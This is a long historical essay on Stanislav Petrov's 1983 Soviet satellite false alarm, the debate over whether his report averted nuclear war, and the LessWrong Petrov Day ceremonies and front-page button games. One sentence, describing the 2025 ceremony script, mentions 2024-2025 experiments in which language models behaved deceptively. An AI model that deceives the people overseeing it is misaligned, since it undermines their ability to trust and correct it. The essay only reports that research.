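# Stanislav Petrov and the 1983 false alarm as a parable in AI safety

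## What happened at the Soviet warning centre on 26 September 1983

Stanislav Petrov (1939–2017) was a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet Air Defence Forces. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, he was the duty officer at the command centre for Oko, the satellite system that watched the United States for missile launches, when its computer reported incoming American missiles. Petrov correctly told his superiors that the alarm was false. In the popular version of the story, he alone prevented a computer error from starting a nuclear war. Writers on AI safety often retell it as an argument for human judgment over automated systems, and readers of the online forum LessWrong observe the date as Petrov Day.

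How much we can conclude from the story depends partly on details that short retellings leave out, such as who had already received the alarm when Petrov picked up the telephone. The evidence for those details is thin. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, calls the documentary record of Soviet nuclear accidents "virtually nonexistent", so historians work from memoirs, semi-official histories and interviews. The main witness to events inside the control room is Petrov, speaking fifteen to thirty years later. The American journalist David Hoffman wrote about him in The Washington Post in February 1999, interviewed him in 2006 and told the story again in his book *The Dead Hand* (2009), on which Podvig relies for much of the sequence of events. Petrov's interviews agree on the outline but differ on quite a few details.

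### The setting

On 1 September 1983 the Soviet military shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, a passenger jet that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. Relations with Washington were already bad. Earlier that year President Reagan had called the Soviet Union an evil empire and announced a missile defence programme, and NATO was about to place Pershing II missiles in West Germany in response to Soviet SS-20s. Leaders in Moscow feared a surprise first strike and had agents abroad looking for signs of one. Libak (2004), who interviewed Petrov for the Danish newspaper Weekendavisen in *Nuclear War*, writes that those agents did little to play the threat down because they thought the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, wanted his worries confirmed. Petrov told her that his training had taught him to think the Americans might easily decide to attack. He had learned to read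 English but not to speak it, because officers like him were not supposed to talk to anyone from the West.

### How Oko worked

Soviet ground radars could detect warheads only once they rose above the horizon, which left the leadership perhaps 15 minutes to decide what to do. The Oko ("eye") satellite system was meant to extend that to about 30 minutes by detecting the launch itself.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, reconstructed the design from orbital mechanics and public data. Each satellite flew a long elliptical orbit that took it from about 1,200 km above the Earth to about 32,000 km and back in 12 hours. Once a day it reached its highest point over northern Europe, where it viewed the American missile fields almost edge-on. The designers chose this angle so that a rising missile would soon appear against black space. A satellite looking straight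 down would have to distinguish the rocket's exhaust plume from sunlight reflected by clouds and ground, which is bright in the infrared.

A narrow filter also helped. Hot water vapour and carbon dioxide in the exhaust radiate strongly at certain infrared wavelengths, and the same gases in the cold lower atmosphere absorb sunlight at those wavelengths, so the Earth looks dark. But this absorption also hides the missile's plume early in its flight. At a wavelength of 2.7 micrometres the plume would appear only when the missile had climbed 10 to 15 km, and at 4.3 micrometres only at 30 to 40 km. The designers accepted detecting launches about a minute late in exchange for fewer false alarms.

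The satellites sent their images in real time to Serpukhov-15, a closed military site about 70 km south-west of Moscow. There a computer called the M-10 searched the signal for launches and worked out each missile's type, path and point of impact. Operators could also watch the images on monitors, where a real launch showed up as a bright, lengthening funnel. Petrov had watched many American test launches and space shots this way.

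Oko was new and had a poor record. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) records that only seven of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, worked for more than 100 days. Each carried an explosive charge meant to destroy it if it lost contact with the ground, and 11 of the first 31 satellites were destroyed this way before the designers removed the charges in 1983. The system began limited operations in 1978 but did not go on combat duty until 1982, when its software problems were still unsolved.

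### The night in order

Petrov was standing in for a friend that night and did not normally serve as commander. He was deputy head of an analysis department and had written the instructions for the technical staff. His post was a glass-walled room above the operations floor, where two large electronic maps showed the Soviet Union and the United States.

The first alarm came at half past midnight, according to Lebedev's *The Man Who Saved the World Finally Recognized* (2004). A siren sounded and a display lit up with the word "launch". Petrov said he sat still for several seconds. The operators below had jumped up and were looking to see what he would do, and he began giving orders. About a minute later the siren sounded for a second missile, then a third, fourth and fifth, and the display changed to "missile strike". In Pavel Aksenov's 2013 interview for the BBC, *Stanislav Petrov*, he recalled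 that the computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". He had told the story many times by then, and he compared his chair to a hot frying pan, as he had nine years earlier in The Christian Science Monitor's *US and Russia nukes*.

In Libak's interview, the button marked "Start" is an indicator that blinked when the computer detected an American launch. Lebedev instead describes a red button marked "START" with which Petrov could have set off a counterstrike. Libak's version makes better sense, because "start" is an ordinary Russian word for the launch of a rocket. Petrov's job was to assess warnings and pass them on.

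Petrov's crew checked the equipment and the software and found nothing wrong, but the operators watching the satellite picture could see no plume. Petrov called the next command post up, north of Moscow, on the direct line. The officer there already had the alarm on his display. "I can see it; take it easy; do your job," he told Petrov. Some minutes later Petrov reported that the alarm was false. Sun Journal (2004) reported that for much of this time he had an intercom to his staff in one hand and the telephone in the other.

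Petrov did not keep the warning to himself, although respectable sources say he did. The BBC article opens by saying that he decided not to report the launches to his superiors, in breach of his instructions, but later describes him telephoning army headquarters to report a malfunction. Forden and colleagues wrote that he "took no action", while allowing that the warnings may have gone to the General Staff automatically. Podvig, writing 25 years later, says more firmly that the system automatically sent the alarm to the command centre of the early-warning army. He adds that the alarm appears to have reached the General Staff, with Petrov's assessment following it up the same chain. This does not settle what the officers at those levels would have done without his call.

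By Libak's account, Petrov had eight to ten minutes to decide, but the ground radars would detect missiles about 15 minutes later than the satellites. The radar screens would therefore have been blank at that point even in a real attack, though many accounts say the lack of radar detections helped convince him that the alarm was false. When he decided, he lacked visual confirmation from Oko's own pictures. In the BBC interview, Petrov says "satellite radar operators" told him they had registered no missiles, and these were probably the people watching those pictures. He added that they were only a support service and that his orders put the computer's reading first.

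The radars mattered afterwards, when Petrov could only wait. He said in 2013 that it took 23 minutes before he realised that nothing had happened and felt relief. General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile-warning and missile-defence forces but was not in the room, remembered it as much quicker. He told Lebedev that Petrov had informed the command posts "literally within a minute", which is hard to reconcile with five alarms spread over several minutes.

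### Sunlight on cloud

The satellite on watch was Cosmos 1382, then close to the top of its orbit. Forden and colleagues calculated that a line from it through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American missile field, and on into space would have met the sun when the alarm sounded. Their explanation is that sunlight reflected off scattered clouds over Malmstrom, which were high enough to be above most of the air that would normally absorb the reflected light. Such clouds usually scatter sunlight in every direction, but near the autumn equinox the sun, the missile field and the satellite could line up so that the clouds reflected a concentrated glint at the sensor. The satellite's edge-on view was meant to keep out reflected sunlight, but in this alignment it let in far more than usual. The computer counted the glints from successive clouds as separate launches.

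They presented this as a best guess. Soviet accounts give it some support. According to Votintsev's memoirs, a commission that reported to the defence minister found that the software had processed the signal wrongly in difficult lighting. Petrov told Libak that scientists spent several years and several thick reports on the question, and that under rare conditions American territory could act like a mirror for the satellite. The two explanations are compatible, with the sensor picking up real light and the program mistaking it for rocket exhaust. Sun Journal reported instead that the authorities blamed computer assembly technicians in Moldova, which fits none of the other accounts. The reported launch site also varies, since Petrov remembered the light on his map blinking at a base on the American east coast, far from Montana.

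To prevent similar false alarms, the Soviet Union added a second viewpoint. From 1984 it apparently kept one warning satellite in geostationary orbit over the eastern Atlantic, where it stayed above the same spot on Earth. Podvig's list of launches dates the launch of Cosmos 1546, bound for such an orbit, to 29 March 1984. Sunlight reflected into one satellite would then miss the other, so at least one would always have a clear view of the missile fields. Engineers also changed the hardware and software to filter out such reflections.

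### Petrov's reasons and his doubts

Over the years Petrov gave four reasons for thinking the alarm false.

- Five missiles made no sense as a first strike. "Five missiles wouldn't wipe us out," he told Lebedev, when the Americans had a thousand ready. A real attack would come as a barrage meant to cripple the Soviet Union before it could answer. Physics Today gives this as his main reason.
- The system was new. It had been on combat duty for less than a year, and as an engineer who worked on it he knew how raw it was.
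- The alert had come through its checks too easily. There were 28 or 29 levels of verification, he told the BBC, and he doubted that a target could clear all of them under the circumstances. (The South China Morning Post's *No Hollywood ending for the man who saved the world* has more than 30 checks.)
- Nothing else confirmed it. The operators saw no plume, and later the radars saw no warheads.

The third is odd because passing more checks should make an alarm more believable, and someone who trusted the machine would have been nearly certain, from the same display, that it was real. Petrov also recalled noticing, shortly before midnight, that the line between day and night ran across the United States on his screen, and he thought the abrupt change of light might have upset the satellite's calculations. That was close to the real cause, though he gave this account after the investigation.

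Petrov's reasoning also rested on his general view of the enemy. He told Libak that the Americans knew they would lose at least half of their own population if they attacked, and that he considered them "a militant nation, but not a suicidal one". He gave Lebedev a different kind of reason, about which mistake he could live with rather than whether the missiles were real. Whenever he came on duty, he said, he imagined taking responsibility for starting a third world war and told himself that he would not.

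In 2013 Petrov put the odds that night at 50-50 and admitted that he had never been absolutely certain the alarm was false. He gave the same figure two years later in The Times of Israel's *32 years ago, this man saved the world*. If that is an honest memory, his four reasons for doubting the alarm, which look convincing in a list, brought him only to even odds, and his unwillingness to start a war probably also influenced his decision. The reasons may also have become tidier with each telling. His view of his own importance certainly changed. In 2004 he said it was difficult to know whether others would have acted differently, but by 2013 he believed that anyone else on shift would have raised the alarm, because his colleagues were all professional soldiers and he alone had a civilian education.

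### Reprimand, retirement and disclosure

Senior officers reached the bunker within about an hour. Votintsev, the first to hear Petrov's story, later said that he had noted Petrov's "correct actions". Petrov remembered that the commander who came also promised to recommend him for a medal, but he never received one. The defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, ordered an inquiry, whose members questioned Petrov and reprimanded him for not keeping the log as events unfolded.

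Petrov thought the investigators wanted a scapegoat. They had found many faults in a system the military had rushed into service, and rewarding the man who had distrusted it would have embarrassed those responsible. He said to Lebedev that it would have looked "like they're all horrible and I'm the only one who's any good". He told the story without much bitterness. The Sun Journal reported that he received no further promotion but kept working command shifts, and that he denied anyone had persecuted him.

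Petrov left the service in 1984. Lebedev said he left because the stress had exhausted him, while Libak said he left because his wife was ill. Petrov then worked for the institute that had developed Oko, and later lived on a small pension in Fryazino, a town near Moscow, where he died on 19 May 2017.

Petrov kept silent for ten years because he thought it shameful for the Soviet army that its system had failed in this way. Votintsev made the incident public in 1993, in memoirs that ran in issues 8 to 11 of the Russian journal of military history. Podvig cites these memoirs, including their account of the commission's findings. Popular accounts often date the disclosure to 1998, but the 1993 date also agrees with Petrov's ten years of silence. The Western press covered the story later. BBC television interviewed Petrov in October 1998, and Hoffman's article followed four months later.

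## Whether Petrov's decision prevented a nuclear war

Crediting Petrov with preventing a nuclear war assumes that one would have followed if he had confirmed the alarm. His superiors would have had to believe him, the Soviet leadership would have had to order a strike in response, and the missiles would have had to launch before anyone found the mistake. The chance of war after a wrong call from Petrov is the product of the chances of these three steps, each given the ones before it. The popular claim that he prevented a war therefore requires all three to be close to certain. If each step had even odds, the chance of war would be one in eight.

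Pavel Podvig set out the main case against the claim that Petrov's decision prevented a nuclear war in October 2022, on the blog of his Russian Nuclear Forces Project. He accepts Petrov's account of the night, but his doubts are about the command posts above Petrov and the procedure for launching Soviet missiles.

### Whether his superiors would have believed him

The early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff each had a command centre that ranked above Petrov's satellite centre. Only the General Staff could begin the procedure for using nuclear weapons. The system graded alarms as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch, and the more serious alarms may have gone to the top automatically. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, duty officers at the higher posts would have used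 all the information they had, including the satellite's images. Petrov's operators could find no missile plume in those images, and the higher officers might have noticed its absence too.

The Soviet command had also dealt with false alarms before. Podvig describes one from 13 January 1978, when the commander of a radar unit in the Far East, showing his equipment to a visiting party official, ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army called it off about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979 a radar computer treated the stored path of an American missile, used for calibration, as a real attack. Neither alarm led the leadership to start the launch procedure. In the mid-1970s a technical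 fault sent the missile forces a false order to go on combat alert, and only one of about thirty command centres obeyed.

None of these cases quite matches 1983. The commander in the Far East had caused the alarm himself, so its source was easy to trace, whereas Petrov's crew checked their equipment and found no fault. The international situation was also worse in 1983. In 2022 Podvig was certain that someone higher up would have recognised the alarm as false, but in 2025 he called this likely. "Likely" fits the evidence better, since nobody knows how senior officers would have treated a confirmation from the duty officer.

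### What the Soviet Union planned to do with a warning

If Petrov had reported an attack and his superiors had believed him, what happened next would have depended on Soviet plans for retaliation. Podvig thinks most people assume that the Soviet Union copied the American plans.

Under launch on warning, a country fires its missiles when its sensors report an attack, before any warhead has exploded. Under launch under attack, as Podvig uses the term for Soviet plans, it waits for the first explosions, then fires its surviving missiles while other warheads are still on their way. In a deep second strike, it retaliates after the whole attack with whatever is left. By Podvig's account, the Soviet Union chose the deep second strike around 1970, after considering and rejecting launch on warning. In 1983 it was partway through a costly move to launch under attack, which required building missiles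 and electronics that could survive nearby nuclear explosions.

Geography was one reason for rejecting launch on warning. The Soviet Union had no radars far beyond its borders, so it could not confirm a satellite warning until only minutes remained for a decision. The military also expected enough missiles to survive an attack to retaliate. According to one Soviet document, only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Commanders who believe this are under less pressure to fire their missiles before they lose them.

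In peacetime the Soviet missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. If the General Staff judged an alarm credible, its duty officer would set up a secure conference call, which probably had to include the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. They could issue a preliminary command, which made a launch possible but did not order one. They would then wait for confirmation of the attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Even then they could decide not to respond, for instance if a single warhead had exploded, apparently by accident.

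The preliminary command also allowed a reserve command post to order a launch by itself if it detected nuclear explosions and had lost contact with the leadership. On 26 September there would have been no explosions and no loss of contact. If the leaders had followed this procedure, the false alarm could have led them no further than the preliminary command.

The evidence that Soviet leaders would have waited for explosions is good, but much of it comes from one man, Gennady Khromov, who worked with the Soviet Military Industrial Commission from the 1960s. Khromov handwrote comments in a copy of Podvig's 2001 book, and Podvig published two of them in a 2019 post for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project. In one, Khromov wrote that the order to launch under attack could come "only after first nuclear explosions" on the country's territory.

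He was correcting the book, which had listed launch on warning as a main Soviet option. Podvig attributes the error to the influence of American terminology. Khromov defined the Russian term *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* as a strike after the first warheads have landed, but it often appears in English as "launch on warning". Some Western descriptions may therefore disagree with Podvig only because of the translation.

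Some of the disagreement is about whether the Soviet Union had a policy of launch on warning. Blair (1993), in *The logic of accidental nuclear war*, argued that both superpowers had adopted it. Blair was a former launch officer for American Minuteman missiles, and the National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified documents, calls him the most persistent and well-informed critic of the practice. According to his publisher, he had also talked to Russian launch officers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* likewise describes the whole Soviet command system as built for launch on warning. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) notes that neither the Soviet Union nor Russia explicitly declared a strategy of waiting out an attack.

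Podvig wrote in 2025 that the procedure technically allowed a true launch on warning, although the risks would have been extreme. Waiting for explosions therefore seems to have been a policy, which frightened leaders could in principle have abandoned. The preliminary command, however, was built into the launch system. When a reader asked beneath the 2019 post whether a General Secretary could have skipped it, the reply was that there was no such shortcut and that he did not have sole authority anyway.

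### How soon the error would have come to light

According to the 2001 chapter, the Soviet supreme commander could send the launch order and codes only after the warning system had issued a formal "missile attack" signal, which required radars to confirm what the satellites had seen. The radars were due to report about 15 minutes after the satellites, and about 15 minutes before the supposed impact. They would have found no missiles. To launch without waiting for the radars, the leaders could have had the signal generated by hand, as they would have done for a first strike, but the supreme commander and the defence minister both had to order it.

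Russia's mission to the United Nations made a similar argument in a press release on 19 January 2006, the day the Association of World Citizens honoured Petrov at the UN in New York. It said that no one person could have started or prevented a nuclear war, because a decision to use nuclear weapons needed confirmation from several systems, such as ground radars, satellites and intelligence reports. Russia had an obvious interest in saying so, since a government with thousands of warheads does not want people to think that a patch of bright cloud could trigger a launch. The mission also went too far when it ruled out even considering nuclear use on the data of a single system. In Podvig's description, an alarm from the satellites might have brought the leaders to the telephone.

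The requirement for confirmation is still credible, because the 2001 chapter also describes one. But it is a weaker safeguard than Podvig's, because a country can require its satellites and radars to agree and still fire before anything explodes.

### Whether 1983 was an exception

Bright Star Sound's *Skepticism*, a web page that reproduces the press release, makes the obvious reply that Soviet leaders might not have followed standard protocol in the autumn of 1983. It quotes Blair, who said that the Soviet system as a whole "was geared to expect an attack and to retaliate very quickly to it". He thought it was nervous and prone to accidents, and saw the shooting down of the Korean airliner three weeks before the false alarm as proof. The page also quotes Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB chief of foreign counterintelligence who knew Andropov well. Kalugin thought the danger was that the leaders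 would think, "The Americans may attack, so we better attack first."

There is plenty of evidence of Soviet fear of a nuclear attack. The National Security Archive (2018) published speeches from 1981 in which Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that their main objective was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled that Andropov was probably the only General Secretary he served under who believed an attack could come at any moment. The Soviet military also rehearsed a pre-emptive strike in a 1983 exercise.

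Kalugin's remark does not refute Podvig's point about procedure. Kalugin feared a first strike, which must come before the enemy fires, and Petrov's screen showed that the enemy had already fired. A first strike would not have needed a satellite alarm, although an alarm might have helped those who wanted to attack. Blair's remark is more relevant because he was talking about retaliation, but he describes a mood and a state of readiness without explaining how a launch could have bypassed the preliminary command, or why the leaders would have fired before the radars could report. If he is right, the policy of waiting was more likely to fail than Podvig allows, which would raise the odds of a launch without making one probable.

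Viktor Surikov, a Soviet missile specialist, offers stronger support for Blair. John Hines interviewed him in 1993 for a Pentagon-funded study, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995). Surikov said the basic Soviet posture was pre-emption, because the leaders who really knew the systems did not believe they could ride out an attack and respond effectively. If so, those leaders would have had a reason not to wait. But General Andrian Danilevich, who helped write the General Staff's main reference work on strategy, told Hines and colleagues for the same study that by 1981 the General Staff had firmly concluded that using nuclear weapons would be catastrophic. He remembered frightening situations in 1983 but no sense within the General Staff of an immediate threat, and thought the KGB may have exaggerated. His evidence matters more here because the General Staff would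 have received and judged Petrov's alarm.

Historians have argued about the 1983 war scare mostly by debating Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise that November that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), Miles used archives from across the former Warsaw Pact to argue that Soviet leaders never considered a pre-emptive strike and that Andropov's much-cited programme for detecting a Western attack was still in early development. He quotes Andropov telling the head of the East German secret police in 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. The National Security Archive, however, considers the confrontation a real danger, though it acknowledged in 2018 that there was no evidence of an imminent Soviet launch.

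The newest document in the dispute came out in November 2025, when the National Security Archive (2025) republished papers on Able Archer that the State Department had removed from its official history, along with a CIA report on how the Warsaw Pact expected nuclear war to begin. The Archive believes the report shows that the Soviet Union did have a doctrine of launch on warning, but the passages it quotes are about preemption. The CIA's analysts described "a strong bias for preemption on a massive scale", and thought that new American missiles in Europe gave Moscow a further incentive to strike when NATO seemed about to use nuclear weapons. The first of those missiles had not yet arrived when Petrov's alarm went off. The report is serious evidence that Soviet planners did not think only of retaliation, but much weaker evidence that they would have launched in response to a satellite warning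 of five missiles, with no war under way in Europe.

A confirmed alarm could more plausibly have led to war gradually. Soviet leaders might have put their forces on high alert, which, according to the 2001 chapter, an adversary can interpret as willingness to strike. Soviet air forces in central Europe did go on an unusually high alert that November, during Able Archer. Leonard Perroots, the American general who dealt with the reports, did not recommend an alert in return. He later asked what might have happened if the Americans had begun to ready their own forces. Petrov's report may have prevented a similar situation in September, but there is no evidence that the General Staff was about to raise the alert.

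### Smaller errors in the standard telling

Several details of the popular story exaggerate how decisive Petrov's part was. He had no launch button, and in peacetime the missiles could not have responded to one anyway. He helped by telephoning his superiors rather than by keeping quiet, which would have left them with the computer's warning and nothing to weigh against it.

Petrov departed from instructions that put the computer's reading first, but nobody had ordered him to launch or to declare the attack real, so the claim that he disobeyed an order is half true at best. His decision still took nerve, because the system's designers were particularly proud that computers, rather than people, made the assessment.

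Petrov was reprimanded for his logbook, not his judgment, and officials were also displeased with the people who had built the system. According to a semi-official Russian history of the country's missile and space defences, the defence minister had a "stern conversation" with the chief designer. The book dates the episode to July 1983, which Podvig suspects is a mistake. The sunlight explanation supports him, because it depends on a date near the autumn equinox.

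### A good decision, whatever it prevented

Podvig's view has not changed much since 2022. He told Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, that "nobody would've pressed the button" and that Petrov's decision took courage.

These two opinions are compatible, because whether Petrov judged well depends on what he knew at the time. He thought the odds that the attack was real were about even, and he could not know how the officers above him would react or how long the leadership would wait. A false confirmation might have done enormous harm. If the attack had been real, the Soviet Union would have had less warning because of his report, but radar would have shown the error within minutes, and by Podvig's account the plan for retaliation did not depend on firing before the first explosions. Calling the alarm false was the better choice even if the General Staff would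 have reached the same conclusion without him.

Podvig concedes that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm or said nothing, so it is hard to say how much danger he removed. The record supports the claim that he slightly reduced the risk of a very large disaster. It does not show that he saved the world, and as far as Podvig knows, Petrov never claimed that he did.

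## Petrov Day and the dispute over what it honours

Petrov Day began with a blog post by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, *9/26 is Petrov Day* (2007). Yudkowsky told the story of the false alarm in a few paragraphs and asked readers to "take a minute to not destroy the world". He hoped that people who decide against starting nuclear wars would one day be as famous as Britney Spears. He did not propose a ceremony or a game.

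The post repeated two doubtful claims. It said that Soviet policy called for launch on warning, but the better evidence suggests that the leadership planned to wait for the first explosions. It also said that Petrov based his judgment "solely" on the belief that the Americans would not attack with only five missiles. A reader objected in the comments that Petrov had also mentioned the lack of confirmation from ground radars and the newness of the system. The post correctly said that Petrov's report would go to his superiors, who would decide whether to start a war, a detail that many later versions leave out.

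Another early commenter asked whether a nuclear war would really have destroyed the world or whether that was a figure of speech, and Yudkowsky conceded the point. Anders Sandberg, who studies global catastrophes, thought a full-scale war would have been terrible for humanity and civilisation but would probably have ended neither. The distinction matters to these readers because they are particularly interested in existential risks, those that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future.

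The story spread quickly anyway. The post appeared on Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in human reasoning. Within two days, Kimer (2007) recommended it on a different blog in *Petrov Day*, quoting the sentence containing "solely" and adding that Petrov had saved the world from nuclear holocaust.

Several readers wanted to do something for Petrov himself, who was living on a small pension. The economist Robin Hanson asked how to send him money. Carl Shulman, who later wrote about competition between AI developers, thought the publicity about Petrov's later life created perverse incentives, and suggested a prize for people who avert very large disasters. The philosopher Nick Bostrom liked the idea and said he would send a small donation. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, eventually awarded a prize of roughly this kind. Its Future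 of Life Award went in 2017 to Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer who refused to agree to fire a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis, and in 2018 to Petrov, who had died the year before.

### The candlelit ceremony

The day acquired a ritual in 2013, six years after the post, when members of Citadel, a Boston-area house shared by rationalists (as many LessWrong readers call themselves), held a ceremony. James Babcock published a revised script the following September so that other groups could use it, and LessWrong now dates the tradition from then. Babcock wrote in *Petrov Day is September 26* (2014) that the purpose was to make catastrophic and existential risk "emotionally salient". He meant the ritual for groups of five to ten people who already knew about such risks, and warned that it was "not for the faint of heart".

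The participants sit in a darkened room and take turns reading aloud. They light one candle for fire, use it to light another for language, and go on through writing, science and industry to computers. Along the way they write down the name of the oldest family member they can name and something surprising they learned that week, and add the papers to a pile that stands for civilisation. When the story reaches Arkhipov, and again when it reaches Petrov, the reader holds the candle for industry so close to the papers that a twitch could set them alight. Someone asks, "What would you have done?" and everybody watches the flame and holds their breath.

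This staging is good theatre, and it acts out the standard telling, in which one unsteady hand decides whether everything burns. Nothing in it represents the General Staff or the preliminary command. The script is more careful, since it says only that a report of an attack "could have" set off a nuclear war. It also includes the treaty that banned the chemicals destroying the ozone layer, a success that no lone hero achieved, and a famous prediction of mass starvation that failed.

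The script then moves from Petrov to AI. The illustrated version that LessWrong's *Petrov Day* presented on 26 September 2025 quotes the mathematician I. J. Good on machines that design better machines, then early papers on why such machines might be dangerous, then experiments from 2024 and 2025 in which language models behaved deceptively. Near the end, someone holds the candle for computers beside two unlit ones, which stand for a good and a bad future. The script argues that most technologies have done far more good than harm and that AI may too, but that nuclear weapons show safety is not guaranteed.

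Some people who like the ceremony find this part of it less useful. Ozy Brennan wrote a version that concentrates on nuclear war. On 1 September 2026 a LessWrong user called laniakea posted *A new version of the Petrov Day booklet*. It combines Babcock's script with three others and drops most of the AI papers, because the friends it was meant for "aren't into AI risks" and would get little from abstracts. It adds three events from 2026: the contributions of OpenAI's models to open problems in mathematics, an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, and the expiry of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals. It also omits Babcock's claim that the Black Death held back science, which laniakea believed to be false.

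The ceremony remains small and domestic. *Petrov Day Ceremony (TODAY)*, a last-minute invitation to a reading in Berkeley in 2024, described about an hour of reading Babcock's booklet by candlelight, which the host and some friends had done for five or six years. Raymond Arnold, who contributed to the script, has compared the experience to a Jewish Seder. The date has also spread beyond people who would attend such a reading. In *Happy Stanislav Petrov Day*, Matey-Coste (2026) asked readers of an environmental newsletter to "take five minutes to not destroy civilization", where Yudkowsky had asked for one minute. He placed the supposed launch site in North Dakota, while other accounts place it in Montana or on the east coast.

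### The button on the front page

Some Petrov Day celebrants wanted the ceremony to give participants real power to destroy something, not just ask them to imagine it. A list of ways to mark the day, posted on LessWrong in September 2019, included a "hardcore" mode in which a large red button sits in the room throughout the ceremony. If anyone presses it, the evening ends and everyone goes home in silence. In a harsher mode, the group may never celebrate Petrov Day again.

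That same month the team that runs LessWrong put a button on the site. Ben Pace, a team member, sent launch codes to 125 trusted users. Any one of them could have taken down the front page for 24 hours, but nobody did.

In 2020 Pace sent codes to about 270 users. Another user, posing as an administrator, messaged one of them, Chris Leong, and falsely told him that he belonged to a smaller group, some of whom had to enter their codes within half an hour to keep the site from going down. Leong entered his code, and the front page went down.

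The 2021 event brought in the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The organisers divided 200 codes between trusted users of the two sites. Each code could take down the other community's front page for a day, but no one used one. Some people told the Forum's staff they had loved the exercise, while others sharply criticised it, and the staff decided to do something different the next year.

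In 2022 the LessWrong team chose participants by karma, the score users earn when others vote for their posts and comments, instead of hand-picking them. The button was meant to open first to users with high karma, then to users with progressively less as the day went on. A coding error let users with zero karma press it, and one of them took down the front page. The team fixed the error and restored the page, but later an eligible user pressed the button and the page went down again.

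What these games measured is uncertain. A launch took down a web page for a day. Until 2021, the organisers gave the codes to people they already trusted, and those people knew their friends were watching. The two failures with identifiable causes are still instructive, because neither required anyone to want the site destroyed. Leong acted on a false message that looked official, and a bug caused the first shutdown of 2022.

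The 2020 hoax was also closer to the events of 1983 than anything the organisers had planned. Like Petrov, Leong received an urgent, official-looking and false report and had little time to assess it, but he believed it. The planned part of the game tested whether a person with no particular reason to press a button would leave it alone, which is an easier test.

### Four virtues

By 2023 the community had argued for several years about what the day was supposed to honour, and the LessWrong team made the argument itself into the event. It sent users a poll asking which of four virtues mattered most:

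- avoiding actions that noticeably raise the chance that civilisation is destroyed;
- accurately reporting what you believe;
- quickly orienting to a new situation;
- resisting social pressure.

After people had voted in the poll, a further message offered them the chance to promote their own choice unilaterally, regardless of how others had voted. The first wave of notifications accidentally spelled Petrov's name "Petroy". The team considered stopping the notifications, but decided that working out whether a system is malfunctioning was a reasonable part of the game.

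All four virtues are easy to find in Petrov, which is probably why the question had gone unsettled for so long. He did not help to start a war, he told his superiors what he thought, he made up his mind in minutes, and he went against instructions that gave the computer priority. But he fits the second virtue less neatly than the others, because he told his superiors that the alarm was false, though he later remembered the odds as even. An accurate report of those odds would have been that he did not know whether the Soviet Union was under attack.

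If his memory was right, the first two virtues conflicted that night, and Petrov chose the first. In his defence, his post may have required a verdict rather than a probability, and a superior who heard "even odds" might have treated it as confirmation. But an early-warning system depends on officers reporting what they believe, and officers who shade their reports towards the outcome they prefer will eventually mislead their superiors. Anyone who ranks accurate reporting highest has to regard Petrov's telephone call as slightly dishonest.

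Speed also conflicts with accuracy. If Petrov had waited for the ground radars, he would have had much better evidence, but his superiors would have lost most of the extra time the satellites were meant to give them.

The 2024 event took up the second virtue. About 300 people opted in to a game between two sides, with ten generals who could launch an attack and two duty officers who, like Petrov, had to interpret an unreliable warning system and report to the generals. In *2024 Petrov Day Retrospective*, Pace explained that he wanted the duty officers' reward to depend on reporting their beliefs. For this to be interesting, the generals needed some legitimate reason to attack, so he weighted their incentives towards launching. In earlier years a launch could inconvenience tens of thousands of readers, but he limited the damage so that only people who had opted in could lose their front page.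 Pace hoped this would give the generals a real choice instead of "a performative ritual".

Neither side launched. The most alarming moment seems to have come from a duty officer whose conditional report had about a 40 percent chance of announcing an attack. This complicates the view that the lesson of Petrov Day is simply to be the right sort of person, because an officer who tries to report faithfully can still create a substantial chance that the generals will hear that missiles are on the way.

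The 2024 design was also much closer to what happened in 1983 than the button was, because its duty officers, like Petrov, could only report to people who would make their own decision.

The EA Forum stopped using buttons. For the fortieth anniversary, its *Petrov Day, nuclear risk, and related discussions* (2023) announced question-and-answer sessions with Andy Weber, a former American assistant secretary of defense, and Christian Ruhl, who researches global catastrophic risks. It said Petrov "might have" prevented a nuclear war, a more cautious claim than most tributes make, but it repeated the mistaken idea that he held back his report while waiting for corroboration. A year later, the Forum's Toby Tremlett marked the day by asking in a post what a Petrovian virtue is.

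### Whether the button rewards conformity

The most damaging criticism of the button concerns the fourth virtue. It comes from a reader's comment on Ruby's *Petrov Day Retrospective* (2021), the organisers' account of that year's event. The commenter argued that people admire Petrov as a conscientious objector of a sort, who abandoned what his duty seemed to require despite social pressure and the risk to his career. A LessWrong user with a launch code faces the opposite pressure, because the whole community wants the button left alone and anyone who presses it can expect to be blamed. The commenter concluded that when nobody presses it, community members have shown that they "fall in line and do what they are told".

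As Petrov understood his position in 1983, he could resist pressure and avoid disaster with the same action. On the website, users can defy the group only by pressing the button and doing the damage. Those who leave it alone out of principle also can't be told apart from those who fear embarrassment, so a day when nobody presses it doesn't show which motive is more common in the community. Leong's case also supports the commenter's point, because he brought the site down by obeying what he took to be an instruction, which a more stubborn person would have ignored.

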